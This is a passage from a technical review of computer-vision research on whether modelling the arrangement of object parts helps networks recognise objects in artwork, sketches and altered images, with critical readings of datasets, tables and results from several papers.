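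The number of pictures is also unclear, because Cai and colleagues mention 10,356 images, but 50 classes of at most 138 images would total no more than 6,900. Hall and colleagues left the eigenvalues out of the later version and wrote that the idea "remains untested".

Cai and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distributions of photographs and artworks differ. It was 0.466, compared with 0.047 to 0.292 for pairs of photograph collections commonly used to test domain adaptation. The larger difference may help explain why standard adaptation methods failed on Photo-Art-50. A simple SIFT classifier trained on photographs got 36% of the artworks right, while the adapted versions got only 29% to 32%.

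In the other measurement, which Boulton and Hall later cited, Cai and colleagues reduced each picture to four numbers and compared the distances between the averages for each class. In 67% of the comparisons, the photographs and artworks of one class were further apart than two different classes in the same depiction.

### People in Picasso's paintings

Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014) tested part-based models on much stranger pictures in *Detecting People in Cubist Art*. They collected 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicate that they show people. Some are lifelike portraits, while others break a figure into pieces and rearrange them. Eighteen participants each drew boxes around the people in 146 of the paintings, and the researchers combined these boxes to define the correct answers.

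They compared four detectors, all trained on photographs of people:

- the rigid HOG template of Dalal and Triggs
- the deformable part model
- Poselets, which uses HOG templates for parts of the body and learns them from photographs in which people have marked the body parts
- R-CNN, which proposes about 2,000 regions in an image and classifies each one using features from a convolutional network.

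The deformable part model did best, with an AP of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poselets and R-CNN came next. The rigid template found many of the figures but raised so many false alarms that it was almost useless. None of the detectors performed nearly as well as people, whose boxes mostly agreed well with one another's.

The deformable part model has an AP of 0.38 on the paintings and 0.41 on a standard set of photographs, but this small gap understates the effect of style because the paintings are easier in two respects. One, which Ginosar and colleagues point out, is that the figure usually fills most of the canvas. A box needs only a 50% overlap with the true one to count as correct, so a box around the whole painting passes if the figure takes up 60% of the canvas. The other is that all of the paintings are supposed to contain people, whereas many of the photographs do not, so a detector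 has fewer chances to raise a false alarm on the paintings.

This bias affects the ranking of the four detectors less, since they were all tested on the same paintings. The participants also rated how lifelike the figures were on a scale from 1 to 5. As the paintings became more abstract, the two part-based detectors got steadily worse, much as people did, while the rigid template failed on everything but the most lifelike group. Ginosar and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the human brain represents objects by their parts. Similar declines are weak evidence for that theory, because harder pictures can make two very different systems worse at the same time.

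The results also give little support to the idea that arrangement is the key to recognising art. Cubist painters keep many parts recognisable but rearrange them, so a model that required the usual arrangement should fail. The deformable part model may have done well because it allows for displaced parts and can recognise a face from a fragment. In one painting of a face split into two views, it detected only one view and so misplaced the box around the person.

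R-CNN's weak result is also hard to interpret. The model has no explicit parts, but Ginosar and colleagues note that a convolutional network's filters can act as parts and that its pooling steps allow those parts to move. They suggest that R-CNN may instead have adapted too closely to photographs.

### People-Art

The Bath group then built People-Art, a larger test for finding people. It covers 43 styles of depiction, made up of 41 art movements from an online art collection, plus cartoons and photographs. The group chose people because artists draw them far more often, and in many more styles, than headphones or beer mugs. Cai and colleagues used a test set of 1,617 images, 520 of which contain people.

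The deformable part model scored an AP of 32 out of 100. R-CNN scored 26 after fine-tuning on photographs and 40 after fine-tuning on People-Art. Cai and colleagues do not specify the part-based model's training images, but it is doubtful that they were only photographs. *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (Westlake, Cai and Hall, 2016) lists a nearly identical score of 33 for a deformable part model trained on People-Art. If the earlier model was also trained on People-Art, the fair comparison is with the R-CNN fine-tuned on the same dataset, which scored 8 points higher.

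Westlake and colleagues replaced R-CNN with its successor, Fast R-CNN, and tried several networks inside it. They also tested YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which processes the whole image at once instead of classifying thousands of proposed regions. The table shows AP out of 100 on People-Art and the Picasso paintings. VGG16 is much larger than CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet.

| Detector | Final training images | People-Art | Picasso |
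|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | People-Art | 33 | – |
| Deformable part model | Photographs | – | 38 |
| Fast R-CNN with CaffeNet | Photographs | 36 | 29 |
| Fast R-CNN with VGG16 | Photographs | 43 | 33 |
| YOLO | Photographs | 45 | 53 |
| Fast R-CNN with CaffeNet | People-Art | 46 | 45 |
| Fast R-CNN with VGG16 | People-Art | 59 | 44 |

On People-Art, every network, including those fine-tuned only on photographs, beat the deformable part model. Fine-tuning on art added another 16 points for VGG16. Part-based models' lead over networks had lasted about two years. Kadish and colleagues later reached 68 on People-Art with a detector that also had no explicit parts.

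On the Picasso paintings, the deformable part model still beat the versions of Fast R-CNN trained on photographs. But YOLO, which was also trained on photographs and has no explicit parts, beat the deformable part model by 15 points. Westlake and colleagues believe YOLO's design copes better with abstract art. A detector that processes the whole canvas may also have an advantage when the figure fills most of it.

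The Picasso scores of the art-trained networks are less informative. Westlake and colleagues say they did not train on the Picasso paintings, but they also mention Picasso's cubism among the styles in People-Art. The two collections could even share some paintings.

Small choices in training mattered as much as the type of model. By default, Fast R-CNN takes its negative examples from regions that partly overlap a person. Westlake and colleagues added regions with no overlap, including some from paintings without people. In preliminary tests on People-Art, this raised CaffeNet's AP from 33.7 to 42.5 and VGG16's from 43.9 to 50.0. Those gains are about as large as the deformable part model's six-point lead over photo-trained R-CNN.

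### Does the arrangement explain the results?

The best evidence that modelling the arrangement of parts helps with artwork is the comparison between the deformable part model and the HOG bag of words. The part-based model scored 68% on art and the bag of words 29%. Both use the same kind of local feature and were trained on the same number of photographs, so the choice of feature can't explain the 39-point difference.

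Other differences between the two methods might explain why the deformable part model did better. It learned from boxes drawn around the objects and searched each test image at many positions and sizes, while the bag of words described the image as a whole. The bag of words also sorted patches into 1,000 types, which discards detail that a template keeps. It did capture some layout, because it counted the types in each quarter of the image as well as in the whole. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the penalty for displaced parts contributed to the part-based system's better results.

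Cai and colleagues also argue that the graph beats the deformable part model because it models spatial relations more strongly. In the original study, Wu and colleagues tested versions of the graph with one feature removed, and their results suggest a different cause. The table gives each model's mean average precision in detection after training on 15 photographs and 15 artworks per class.

| Model | Mean average precision |
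|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 83.5 |
| Graph with learned weights, one label per part | 71.1 |
| Graph with two labels per part, no learned weights | 85.8 |
| Graph with two labels per part and learned weights | 89.1 |

With one label per part, the graph scored 12 points lower than the deformable part model, even though the graph compares every pair of parts. Adding a second label raised its score by 18 points, while adding learned weights to the two-label version raised it by only 3.3. Most of the graph's advantage therefore came from describing each part's appearance in more detail, at least when the training images included art.

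A deformable part model with two labels per part would have been a fairer comparison, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test the two-label graph without its links, which would have shown directly how much the arrangement adds.

It is less clear why the graph classified art so well after training only on photographs. Its two labels could not have come from photographed and drawn examples, because the training set had no drawn ones. The program may have split the photographs into two groups that happened to be useful, or the links may have mattered more in that test. Cai and colleagues do not report results with one label for this case.

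*Modelling Visual Objects Invariant to Depictive Style* (Wu and Hall, 2013) describes an earlier model from the same group, which relied only on simple shapes and their arrangement. The model divided each image into nested regions, labelled each region with a shape such as a circle, square or triangle, and linked the regions in a graph. It classified new images by comparing graphs. The test had 20 classes, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows each method's lowest and highest accuracy over 12 combinations of training and test images.

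| Method | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only, no description of the parts | 13 | 25 |
| Contour-based shape model | 24 | 35 |
| Bag of words, SIFT | 43 | 70 |
| Graph of simple shapes | 56 | 67 |

Recognising objects by structure alone was more accurate than guessing but of little practical use. Adding a crude description of each part's shape roughly tripled the accuracy, and the results stayed fairly stable across styles. Hall and colleagues mention an older test on 13 classes in which structure alone exceeded 85% accuracy, so its success seems to have depended heavily on the images.

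Some of that stability comes from the design of the experiment. Every method trained on five images per class when the style stayed the same, but on eight or ten when it changed from photographs to art or the reverse, which made the harder task somewhat easier. But the SIFT bag of words fell from 70% on photographs to 47% on art even with twice as many training photographs, so the graph's advantage across styles is probably real. Wu and Hall used only objects on uncluttered backgrounds, and report that their method fails on small objects in complicated scenes.

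### Adapting to the test images

The adapted part model had the highest detection score of the three part-based models when the training images were photographs and the test images were art. This is not evidence for a better model of arrangement, because its parts and penalties work exactly as in the ordinary version. The difference is that it learns from the test images. After training on photographs, it classifies the artworks and adds the ones it is most confident about to its training set:

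*C* = { *x* in the test set : *s*₁(*x*) > θ₁ and *s*₁(*x*) − *s*₂(*x*) > θ₂ },

where *s*₁ is the highest score that any class gives image *x*, and *s*₂ is the next highest. An image qualifies if its best score is high and clearly ahead of the runner-up. About 580 images did, and the model then trained again with its own guesses as labels.

This is an early form of test-time adaptation, and a fair comparison would give the other methods the same access to the test images. Cai and colleagues also chose the thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ partly because only 5% of the selected images had wrong labels, which they could know only by checking the guesses against correct labels. If those correct labels belonged to the test images, Cai and colleagues tuned the method using the test labels.

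The size of the gain in classification is also uncertain. In the version by Cai and colleagues, adaptation raised accuracy on art from 68% to 78%. But both classification figures for the adapted model are identical to its detection scores, so they may have been copied from the wrong table. Hall and colleagues give 72% instead of 78%, which would reduce the gain from ten points to four. *Beyond Photo-Domain Object Recognition* (Cai, Wu and Hall, 2015) claims only that the adapted model bridges the gap "to some extent".

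### Removing the spatial grid from a network

Westlake and colleagues tested how much arrangement matters inside a neural network. For each proposed region, Fast R-CNN lays a grid over the network's features and keeps the strongest response in each cell. The grid preserves roughly where each pattern occurred, such as whether a face-like pattern was near the top or bottom of the region. The researchers replaced the grid with a single cell covering the whole region, so the later layers received information only about which patterns were present. They then fine-tuned the networks on People-Art as before.

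| Network | With grid | Single cell | With grid, fine-tuned on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 46 | 34 | 36 |
| VGG1024 | 51 | 35 | 36 |
| VGG16 | 59 | 40 | 43 |

Removing the grid lowered VGG16's AP by 19 points. The test is useful because it kept the earlier layers and the training images the same. All three networks did worse when trained on art without the grid than when trained only on photographs with it, so losing the coarse layout was at least as harmful as never having trained on art. Westlake and colleagues take the result as evidence that an object's structure stays constant across styles.

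But a detector needs spatial information to draw a box, whether or not it needs the arrangement of parts to recognise a person. Without the grid, a network may detect a face and two arms but be unable to determine how far the body extends. Removing the grid also shortens the list of features that the later layers receive, which leaves them less information of every kind. Westlake and colleagues did not repeat the test on photographs. If removing the grid did just as much damage there, the result would show that detectors need spatial information, but not that it is especially useful for recognising art.

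## Do deep networks with explicit parts hold up better?

Neural networks overtook the deformable part model at finding people in paintings, but the two approaches can be combined. A deep network can learn to find an object's parts and then classify the object from them. Recent networks of this kind resist adversarial attack better than ordinary networks trained on the same photographs. They are also somewhat more accurate on damaged photographs and on photographs repainted by an algorithm.

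Very little of the evidence comes from artwork. In the studies below, researchers tested only two of the six designs on drawings or paintings of objects, and neither uses explicit parts when it classifies an image.

### ROCK and its rules about touching parts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, based their model, ROCK, on Biederman's theory that people recognise objects from their components. ROCK classifies an image in four steps:

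1. A convolutional network labels each location as background or as a part of a particular class, such as "bird head" or "cat leg". It learns to do this from photographs in which people have outlined the parts.
2. For each class, the program keeps the largest connected region of each part and discards stray patches.
3. It checks which of these parts touch, using rules that the researchers wrote for each class. One rule is that a bird's head joins its torso.
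4. It gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one.

The score for class *c* is

*S*_c = Σ *N*_r *m*_r *P*_r / Σ *N*_r, summed over the rules *r* of that class,

where *m*_r is 1 if the two parts touch and 0 if they don't. *P*_r is the network's confidence added up over the area of both parts, and *N*_r is how often the two parts touch in the training images. Suppose "bird" has only two rules. Head and torso touch in 900 training images, torso and wing in 300, and the confidence is 80 for the first pair and 60 for the second. These numbers are invented. If the image satisfies both rules, the score is 75. Without a visible wing it is still 60, but with the head detached from the torso it falls to 15.

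Rules of this kind seem well suited to drawings because they use only the connections between parts, which are almost all that a child's drawing preserves. But the network, which learned what heads look like from photographs, must first recognise a few crayon strokes as a bird's head. Li and colleagues tested ROCK on photographs and altered photographs, so it is unclear whether it could do this.

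The largest test in the ROCK paper used 20,509 photographs in 125 classes. On unaltered photographs, ROCK scored 66.7% and an ordinary network of similar design 66.3%. When AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to half a brightness step, ROCK scored 28.7% and the ordinary network 22.2%. On photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, ROCK scored 40.4% and the ordinary network 38.2%. After adversarial training, ROCK's lead against attacks of up to eight brightness steps (8/255) ranged from about one point to almost eight, depending on the training method.

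Li and colleagues also removed ROCK's features one at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on this collection, with an attack budget of 0.5/255, and on a smaller one with ten classes, with a budget of 1/255.

| Version | 10 classes, original | 10 classes, attacked | 125 classes, original | 125 classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds whole objects, not parts | 82.2 | 14.4 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
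| Finds parts, no rules | 84.8 | 19.4 | 69.8 | 27.9 |
| Parts and rules, all rules weighted equally | 81.1 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 30.9 |
| Full ROCK | 80.7 | 28.2 | 66.7 | 31.3 |

Finding parts improved accuracy on both original and attacked photographs. The rules, the only component that represents how the parts are arranged, raised accuracy on attacked photographs by three to eight points but lowered it on original photographs by three to four.

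Even ROCK's gain under attack is doubtful. The strongest attacks calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score, but ROCK's check for touching parts returns only 0 or 1, so it gives them no gradual change to follow. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a later paper from the same research group, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that this check could make ROCK look more robust than it is.

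The ROCK researchers anticipated the problem and designed five attacks for their model, including one that skips the check and attacks the rest of the score. They also tried attacks that use only the model's outputs. ROCK outperformed the ordinary networks throughout, but the output-only attacks were fairly weak. ROCK still scored 16.1% against one of them with changes of up to four brightness steps, while the best of the five tailored attacks cut its score to 10.7% with changes of a single step. The output-only results therefore can't rule out a stronger tailored attack, and if one exists, much of the rules' apparent benefit could disappear.

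The test of ROCK that came closest to a change of style used photographs of people repainted with the texture of dogs. When the only possible answers were "person" and "dog", ROCK classified 45.9% of the images as "person", compared with 22.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. ROCK's answers matched the shape about twice as often as the ResNet-50's did, but they still matched the texture more often than the shape.

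### Do the positions of the parts matter?

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) replaced ROCK's written rules and their yes-or-no check with a small learned classifier. A segmentation network built on ResNet-50 maps where each part lies, and the classifier receives only these maps.

In one version, the program reduces each map to five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for the part's centre, and its vertical and horizontal spread. In the vertical direction,

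centre = Σ *p*(*h*) · *h* and spread = √( Σ *p*(*h*) · (*h* − centre)² ),

where *p*(*h*) is the share of the part that lies in row *h* of the image. A second version divides each map into a grid of four by four cells and records how much of the part falls in each. In both versions, the two networks train together to minimise (1 − *k*) · *L*_class + *k* · *L*_parts, where the two *L* terms measure the errors in naming the class and outlining the parts, and *k* sets their relative importance.

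The main test used 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes, such as "quadruped" and "reptile". The table gives percentages for the five-number version and an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. The last three rows are for networks trained without adversarial examples.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Part model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training: original photographs | 74.7 | 86.5 |
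| Standard adversarial training: under attack | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Milder adversarial training: original photographs | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Milder adversarial training: under attack | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Noise, blur and other damage | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Object on a background from another class | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| Photographs repainted by style transfer | 40.6 | 45.7 |

With standard adversarial training, the part model was much more accurate on original photographs and about as accurate under attack. With the milder version, it was about as accurate on original photographs and much more accurate under attack. The gains on damaged, rearranged and repainted photographs are smaller, but Sitawarin and colleagues averaged them over ten training runs and found them statistically significant. Better overall accuracy would not fully explain these gains, because among adversarially trained models with similar accuracy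 on original photographs, the part models usually still did better on these tests.

The part labels caused only some of these improvements. After standard adversarial training, they raised the five-number model's accuracy on original photographs from 78.1% to 86.5%, but its accuracy under attack was 39.9% without them and 39.2% with them. Much of the labels' benefit came from showing where the object was. In the grid version, accuracy on original photographs was 76.9% with no outlines, 83.5% with whole-object outlines and 85.6% with part outlines, so whole-object outlines provided about three quarters of the gain.

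Sitawarin and colleagues wanted their classifier to use the location and size of the parts as well as their presence, but their results suggest that location hardly matters. When they reduced the four-by-four grid to a single cell, the classifier received information about how much of the image each part filled but not where it was. Accuracy was 83.9% on original photographs and 39.9% under attack, the same as with the full grid. They support the use of location by citing another version without spatial information that did slightly worse. But that version also had no learned classifier after the maps, so the lack of spatial information may not explain the difference.

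Location may add so little because the part labels already identify the object's class. The network finds a "quadruped head" rather than just a "head", which settles the class whatever else is in the image. Under successful attacks, the network usually still outlined the parts correctly but labelled them as belonging to the wrong animal, which points to the same explanation.

In both ROCK and this model, an ordinary convolutional network therefore does much of the recognition while detecting the parts. A better test of how parts are arranged would use the same part labels for all classes, such as "head", "leg" and "wheel", and include classes that differ only in the arrangement of those parts.

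More detailed labels may also improve resistance to attack for reasons unrelated to layout. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports, from theory and experiments, that such labels make a network more robust, and describes this as consistent with the results for part-based models.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Li and colleagues criticise the earlier part models for relying on small collections with convenient parts. They built PartImageNet++, a dataset that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing 406,364 part outlines on 100 photographs per class.

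The researchers took the names of parts from an online knowledge base or asked volunteers which parts they considered important. A hammer, for example, has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Some objects were hard to divide into parts, so a flatworm counts as a single part.

These photographs make up less than a tenth of ImageNet's training set, so a segmentation network trained on them outlined the parts in the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues had already found that their model did almost as well with 2,000 photographs labelled by hand and 18,000 labelled automatically as with 20,000 labelled by hand.

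The new training method, MPM, adds small extra layers to a ResNet-50 and trains them to predict the part outlines from the network's intermediate features at three resolutions. This encourages the network to learn features that distinguish parts. The researchers remove the extra layers after training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no explicit parts.

The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. All the networks had adversarial training with a budget of 4/255.

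| Network | Original photographs | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| Part maps, then a classifier (Sitawarin and colleagues' design) | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| MPM, parts predicted at one resolution | 67.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 |
| MPM, hand-drawn outlines only | 65.5 | 33.0 | 9.4 |

On 11 broad classes, Sitawarin and colleagues' design had raised accuracy on original photographs by nearly 12 points after standard adversarial training. On all of ImageNet, the same kind of design raised it by 0.2 points, and raised accuracy under the attack with a budget of 4/255 by 0.6 points. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for the smaller gain is that part labels help most when training images are scarce. The 11-class networks learned from about 20,000 photographs, while the ImageNet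 networks learned from about 1.3 million.

MPM's gains of about one point also depend on training details. Two of its variants did worse under attack than the ordinary ResNet-50, which had no part labels. MPM's advantage was larger against perturbations measured with the ℓ2 norm, where accuracy rose from 21.6% to 24.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether MPM makes mistakes on the same distorted images as people do. Their measure is 0 if a model and people share no more mistakes than chance would produce. Part labels made the network's mistakes only slightly more human-like, raising the score from 0.195 to 0.204, while adversarial training alone raised it to 0.252.

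### Part labels and sketches

In the PartImageNet++ study, Li and colleagues trained the same network on the same ImageNet photographs with and without part labels, then tested it on ImageNet-Sketch to see whether the labels help it recognise drawings. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for ImageNet-Sketch and three other collections. Of the four, only ImageNet-Sketch consists of artwork made by people.

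| Training | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Difficult photographs | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 53.5 |
| Ordinary, with part labels | 25.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial | 25.1 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial, with part labels | 26.4 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 55.9 |

Part labels made no real difference to accuracy on sketches after ordinary training and added 1.3 points after adversarial training. Li and colleagues describe MPM as better on all four collections, but on sketches it was better only with adversarial training.

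The test contains about 50,000 sketches, so a gain of 1.3 points is unlikely to come from the choice of drawings alone. But the study reports no repeated training runs for this comparison, so the gain could partly reflect chance differences in training. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by 0.7 points, which may explain some of the gain. Hermann and colleagues found a much larger gain on the same sketches from colour distortion alone.

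This result counts against the idea that part labels by themselves teach a network to recognise drawings. It is weaker evidence about part-based models in general, because MPM no longer has explicit parts when it classifies a sketch. A deep network that first found the parts of a drawing and then used their layout might do better, or worse if it failed to find the parts. As of 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of such a network with an ordinary one trained on the same images and tested on drawings or paintings.

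### Capsule networks

Other designs try to learn parts or their arrangement without part labels. The best known is the capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length is meant to show how likely a part is to be present, and its direction is meant to represent properties such as the part's position, angle and size.

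Each part's capsule then predicts the vector of the whole object. If *u*_i is the vector for part *i*, its prediction for object *j* is

*û*_j|i = *W*_ij *u*_i,

where *W*_ij is a learned matrix that represents how the part relates to the object. If the nose and the mouth predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, a procedure called routing strengthens their connections to the "face" capsule. If the mouth is above the nose, the predictions disagree and the face gets less support. In principle, a capsule network should therefore notice a wrong arrangement even when all the parts are present.

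Later studies found that capsule networks do not work this way in practice. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examined the components separately, using tests such as shifted, rotated and overlapping digits. Routing and the learned part-to-whole predictions were supposed to make the network robust, but could make it less so. Ordinary convolutional networks that borrowed some of the other components were more robust than the capsule network.

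In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter and colleagues found that capsule networks did not form the intended hierarchy of parts and wholes, and that many capsules stopped contributing during training. They concluded that the original design probably cannot be extended beyond toy problems. In the ROCK paper, Li and colleagues also describe capsule networks as hard to extend to large datasets such as ImageNet.

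None of this concerns artistic style. It also isn't good evidence against using the arrangement of parts, because a network that never formed a hierarchy of parts can't show whether such a hierarchy helps.

### Compositional networks and hidden objects

Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) designed compositional networks to recognise partly hidden objects (*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*). These networks keep the first layers of an ordinary convolutional network but replace the final layers with templates that record which local patterns are likely at each position for a given class. Each class has several templates to cover different views. The "parts" are these recurring local patterns, which the program finds by grouping similar features, so a part may be a piece of a wheel instead of a whole one.

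A separate model describes what occluders (objects in front of the target) tend to look like. At each position *p*, the program uses whichever explanation fits the local features *f*_p better. In simplified form,

score(*c*) = Σ max( log *P*(*f*_p | class *c* at position *p*), log *P*(*f*_p | occluder) ), summed over all positions *p*.

If a tree covers the front of a car, the occluder model accounts for the tree, and the visible rear can still match the car template. Without the occluder model, every position the tree covers would count heavily against "car". In tests on partly hidden vehicles, these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially when much of the vehicle was covered.

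That advantage may not extend to drawings. Some parts of a partly hidden car still look exactly as they would in an ordinary photograph, whereas in a line drawing the local features can be unfamiliar everywhere. The program might then treat the whole object as an occluder. The templates represent where patterns should be, but that information helps only if the patterns are still recognisable in the drawing.

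### Jigsaw training on PACS

Jigsaw training, unlike the two previous designs, was developed for changes of style. Carlucci and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each training image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. An ordinary network then had two tasks: to classify the intact images and to work out which order the shuffled pieces were in. Nine pieces can be arranged in 362,880 ways, so the researchers used a small fixed selection of orders and treated each as a class. The network minimises

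*L*_class + α *L*_order,

where α sets how much the puzzle counts. Both tasks share most of the network, so features learned for the puzzle are also available for classification. The method needs no part labels and no style labels.

On PACS, jigsaw training gave slightly higher average accuracy on unseen styles than plain training did. PACS includes real artwork, but the gain is small enough that it could come from the choice of training settings, so it is weak evidence that learning how image pieces are arranged improved accuracy.

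The puzzle does not require much knowledge of objects either. A network can put some pieces in order by matching lines and colours across their edges, or by learning that sky tends to be at the top. The pieces are squares that do not follow the boundaries of an object's parts, so one may contain a horse's head and some of the fence behind it. Even if the network does learn that heads go above legs, nothing in the training forces it to use this when it names the animal.

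## Do ordinary networks learn the arrangement of parts unprompted?

A network might learn how an object's parts are arranged without being trained on part labels or puzzles, because the arrangement helps it tell objects apart. Tests on silhouettes suggested that convolutional networks don't learn the arrangement. A newer test found that some vision transformers do, but it is unclear whether that helps them recognise artwork.

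### Animals with a mirrored lower half

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that a trained network could classify some silhouettes but no outline drawings or glass figurines. They suspected that it used local features of a shape, such as the curve of an ear, and ignored the shape as a whole. In one experiment, they scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the edges. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* later summarised their conclusion that networks clearly have access to local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape.

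Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, compared how people and networks recognise altered animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the pieces, so that a bear facing left stood on legs facing right. Nearly all the local features stayed intact. These "Frankensteins" were harder for people to recognise, but not for the networks.

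The networks did not depend on a correct arrangement in this test, but they may still be able to use one, because the bear's head was still there and may have been enough for them to recognise it. The method also has little effect on nearly symmetrical shapes, and black silhouettes can hide small differences in configuration. A stricter test would make the arrangement of parts the only available cue.

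### Two animals from the same 16 pieces

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each "object anagram" is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in a four-by-four grid. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description. Here the model makes two predictions of the noise at every step, one for each order of the pieces. The program moves the second prediction back into the first order and adds the two:

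ε = ε_θ(*z*, "wolf") + Π⁻¹[ ε_θ(Π*z*, "elephant") ],

where *z* is the unfinished picture, ε_θ is the model's prediction, Π rearranges the pieces and Π⁻¹ puts them back. The picture therefore moves towards both animals at once. (The formula printed in the paper gives the first description twice, which must be a slip, since the method would then paint two wolves.)

The test has 72 pairs, the number of ways to choose a first and a second animal from nine: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of the *N* pairs in which a network *f* names both animals correctly:

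CSS(*f*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁ and *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂ ].

Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that only tallied the contents of the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero, even if it labelled one picture in every pair correctly.

The two pictures in a pair differ slightly when they reach the network, because Doshi and colleagues crop each one from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes 44% of a corner piece but none of a middle one. This difference seems to do little to help a network tell the pictures apart, because BagNet, which sees only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Its best version got four pairs right, although it classifies 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

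Doshi and colleagues take BagNet's failure as evidence that a network can't pass by using the seams where pieces meet. That holds for seam details up to 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece. A network could still pass by recognising a wolf's head formed by two neighbouring pieces and ignoring the other 14. A high score therefore shows that a network combines pieces, but not necessarily that it uses the layout of the whole animal.

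### What 86 networks scored

The table shows some of the results as percentages. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or class labels.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs right, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4 | 23.6 | 17 |
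| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | – | 77.8 | 56 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks are similar in design and ImageNet accuracy, yet SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right as the other. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network uses arrangement. The best of the 86 networks came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues measured by showing people each picture for three quarters of a second and then asking them to pick one of nine icons.

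With only 72 pairs, small differences between networks are unreliable, such as the five-pair gap between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT-B/16. Doshi and colleagues later tested all 86 networks on 1,440 pairs. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so the broad ranking is reliable.

SigLIP compared each picture with captions. Most of the other networks gave scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the program took the highest score among each animal's classes. Eleven of those classes count as lizards and only three as rabbits, which might favour "lizard" when the scores are close. This could shift a result somewhat, but is very unlikely to shift it by 54 points.

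### Why a higher shape bias barely changed the score

Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and passing on only the strongest responses in each layer all made networks follow outline over texture more often, but none raised their CSS much. In ResNet-50s, CSS stayed about the same however strong the attacks used in adversarial training were.

Shape bias compares two cues, so it rises when a network becomes worse at using texture, even if it is no better at using shape. Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version that also takes account of how many shapes the network gets right:

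corrected bias = √( *S* / (*S* + *T*) ) × √( *S* / *N* ),

where *S* and *T* are the numbers of shape and texture answers and *N* is the number of images. Suppose a network gives 30 shape answers and 50 texture answers on 100 images. Training then suppresses texture, leaving 30 shape answers and only 10 texture answers. The ordinary shape bias doubles from 37.5% to 75%, and the corrected one rises from 34% to 47%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

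When Doshi and colleagues left their networks unchanged but removed the conflicting texture from the background of the images, shape bias rose across the networks by about as much as stylised training had raised it on the standard images. They also mapped which pixels influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and found that its decisions often still depended on small, richly textured fragments instead of the full object.

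A network that classifies by shape using local contours, such as paws and ears, also gets no help from them on an anagram, because both animals contain the same fragments. Across all 86 networks, shape bias and CSS had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

### Blocking a transformer's attention

To find out how the high scorers combine the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted which of a transformer's patches could exchange information through attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, the researchers let every patch exchange information in one of two ways:

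- only with patches up to one or two steps away, counting horizontal and vertical steps
- only with patches further away than that.

They did not directly modify the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches and that the network uses to produce its answer. They then measured how much the token had changed and how many anagrams the network still got right.

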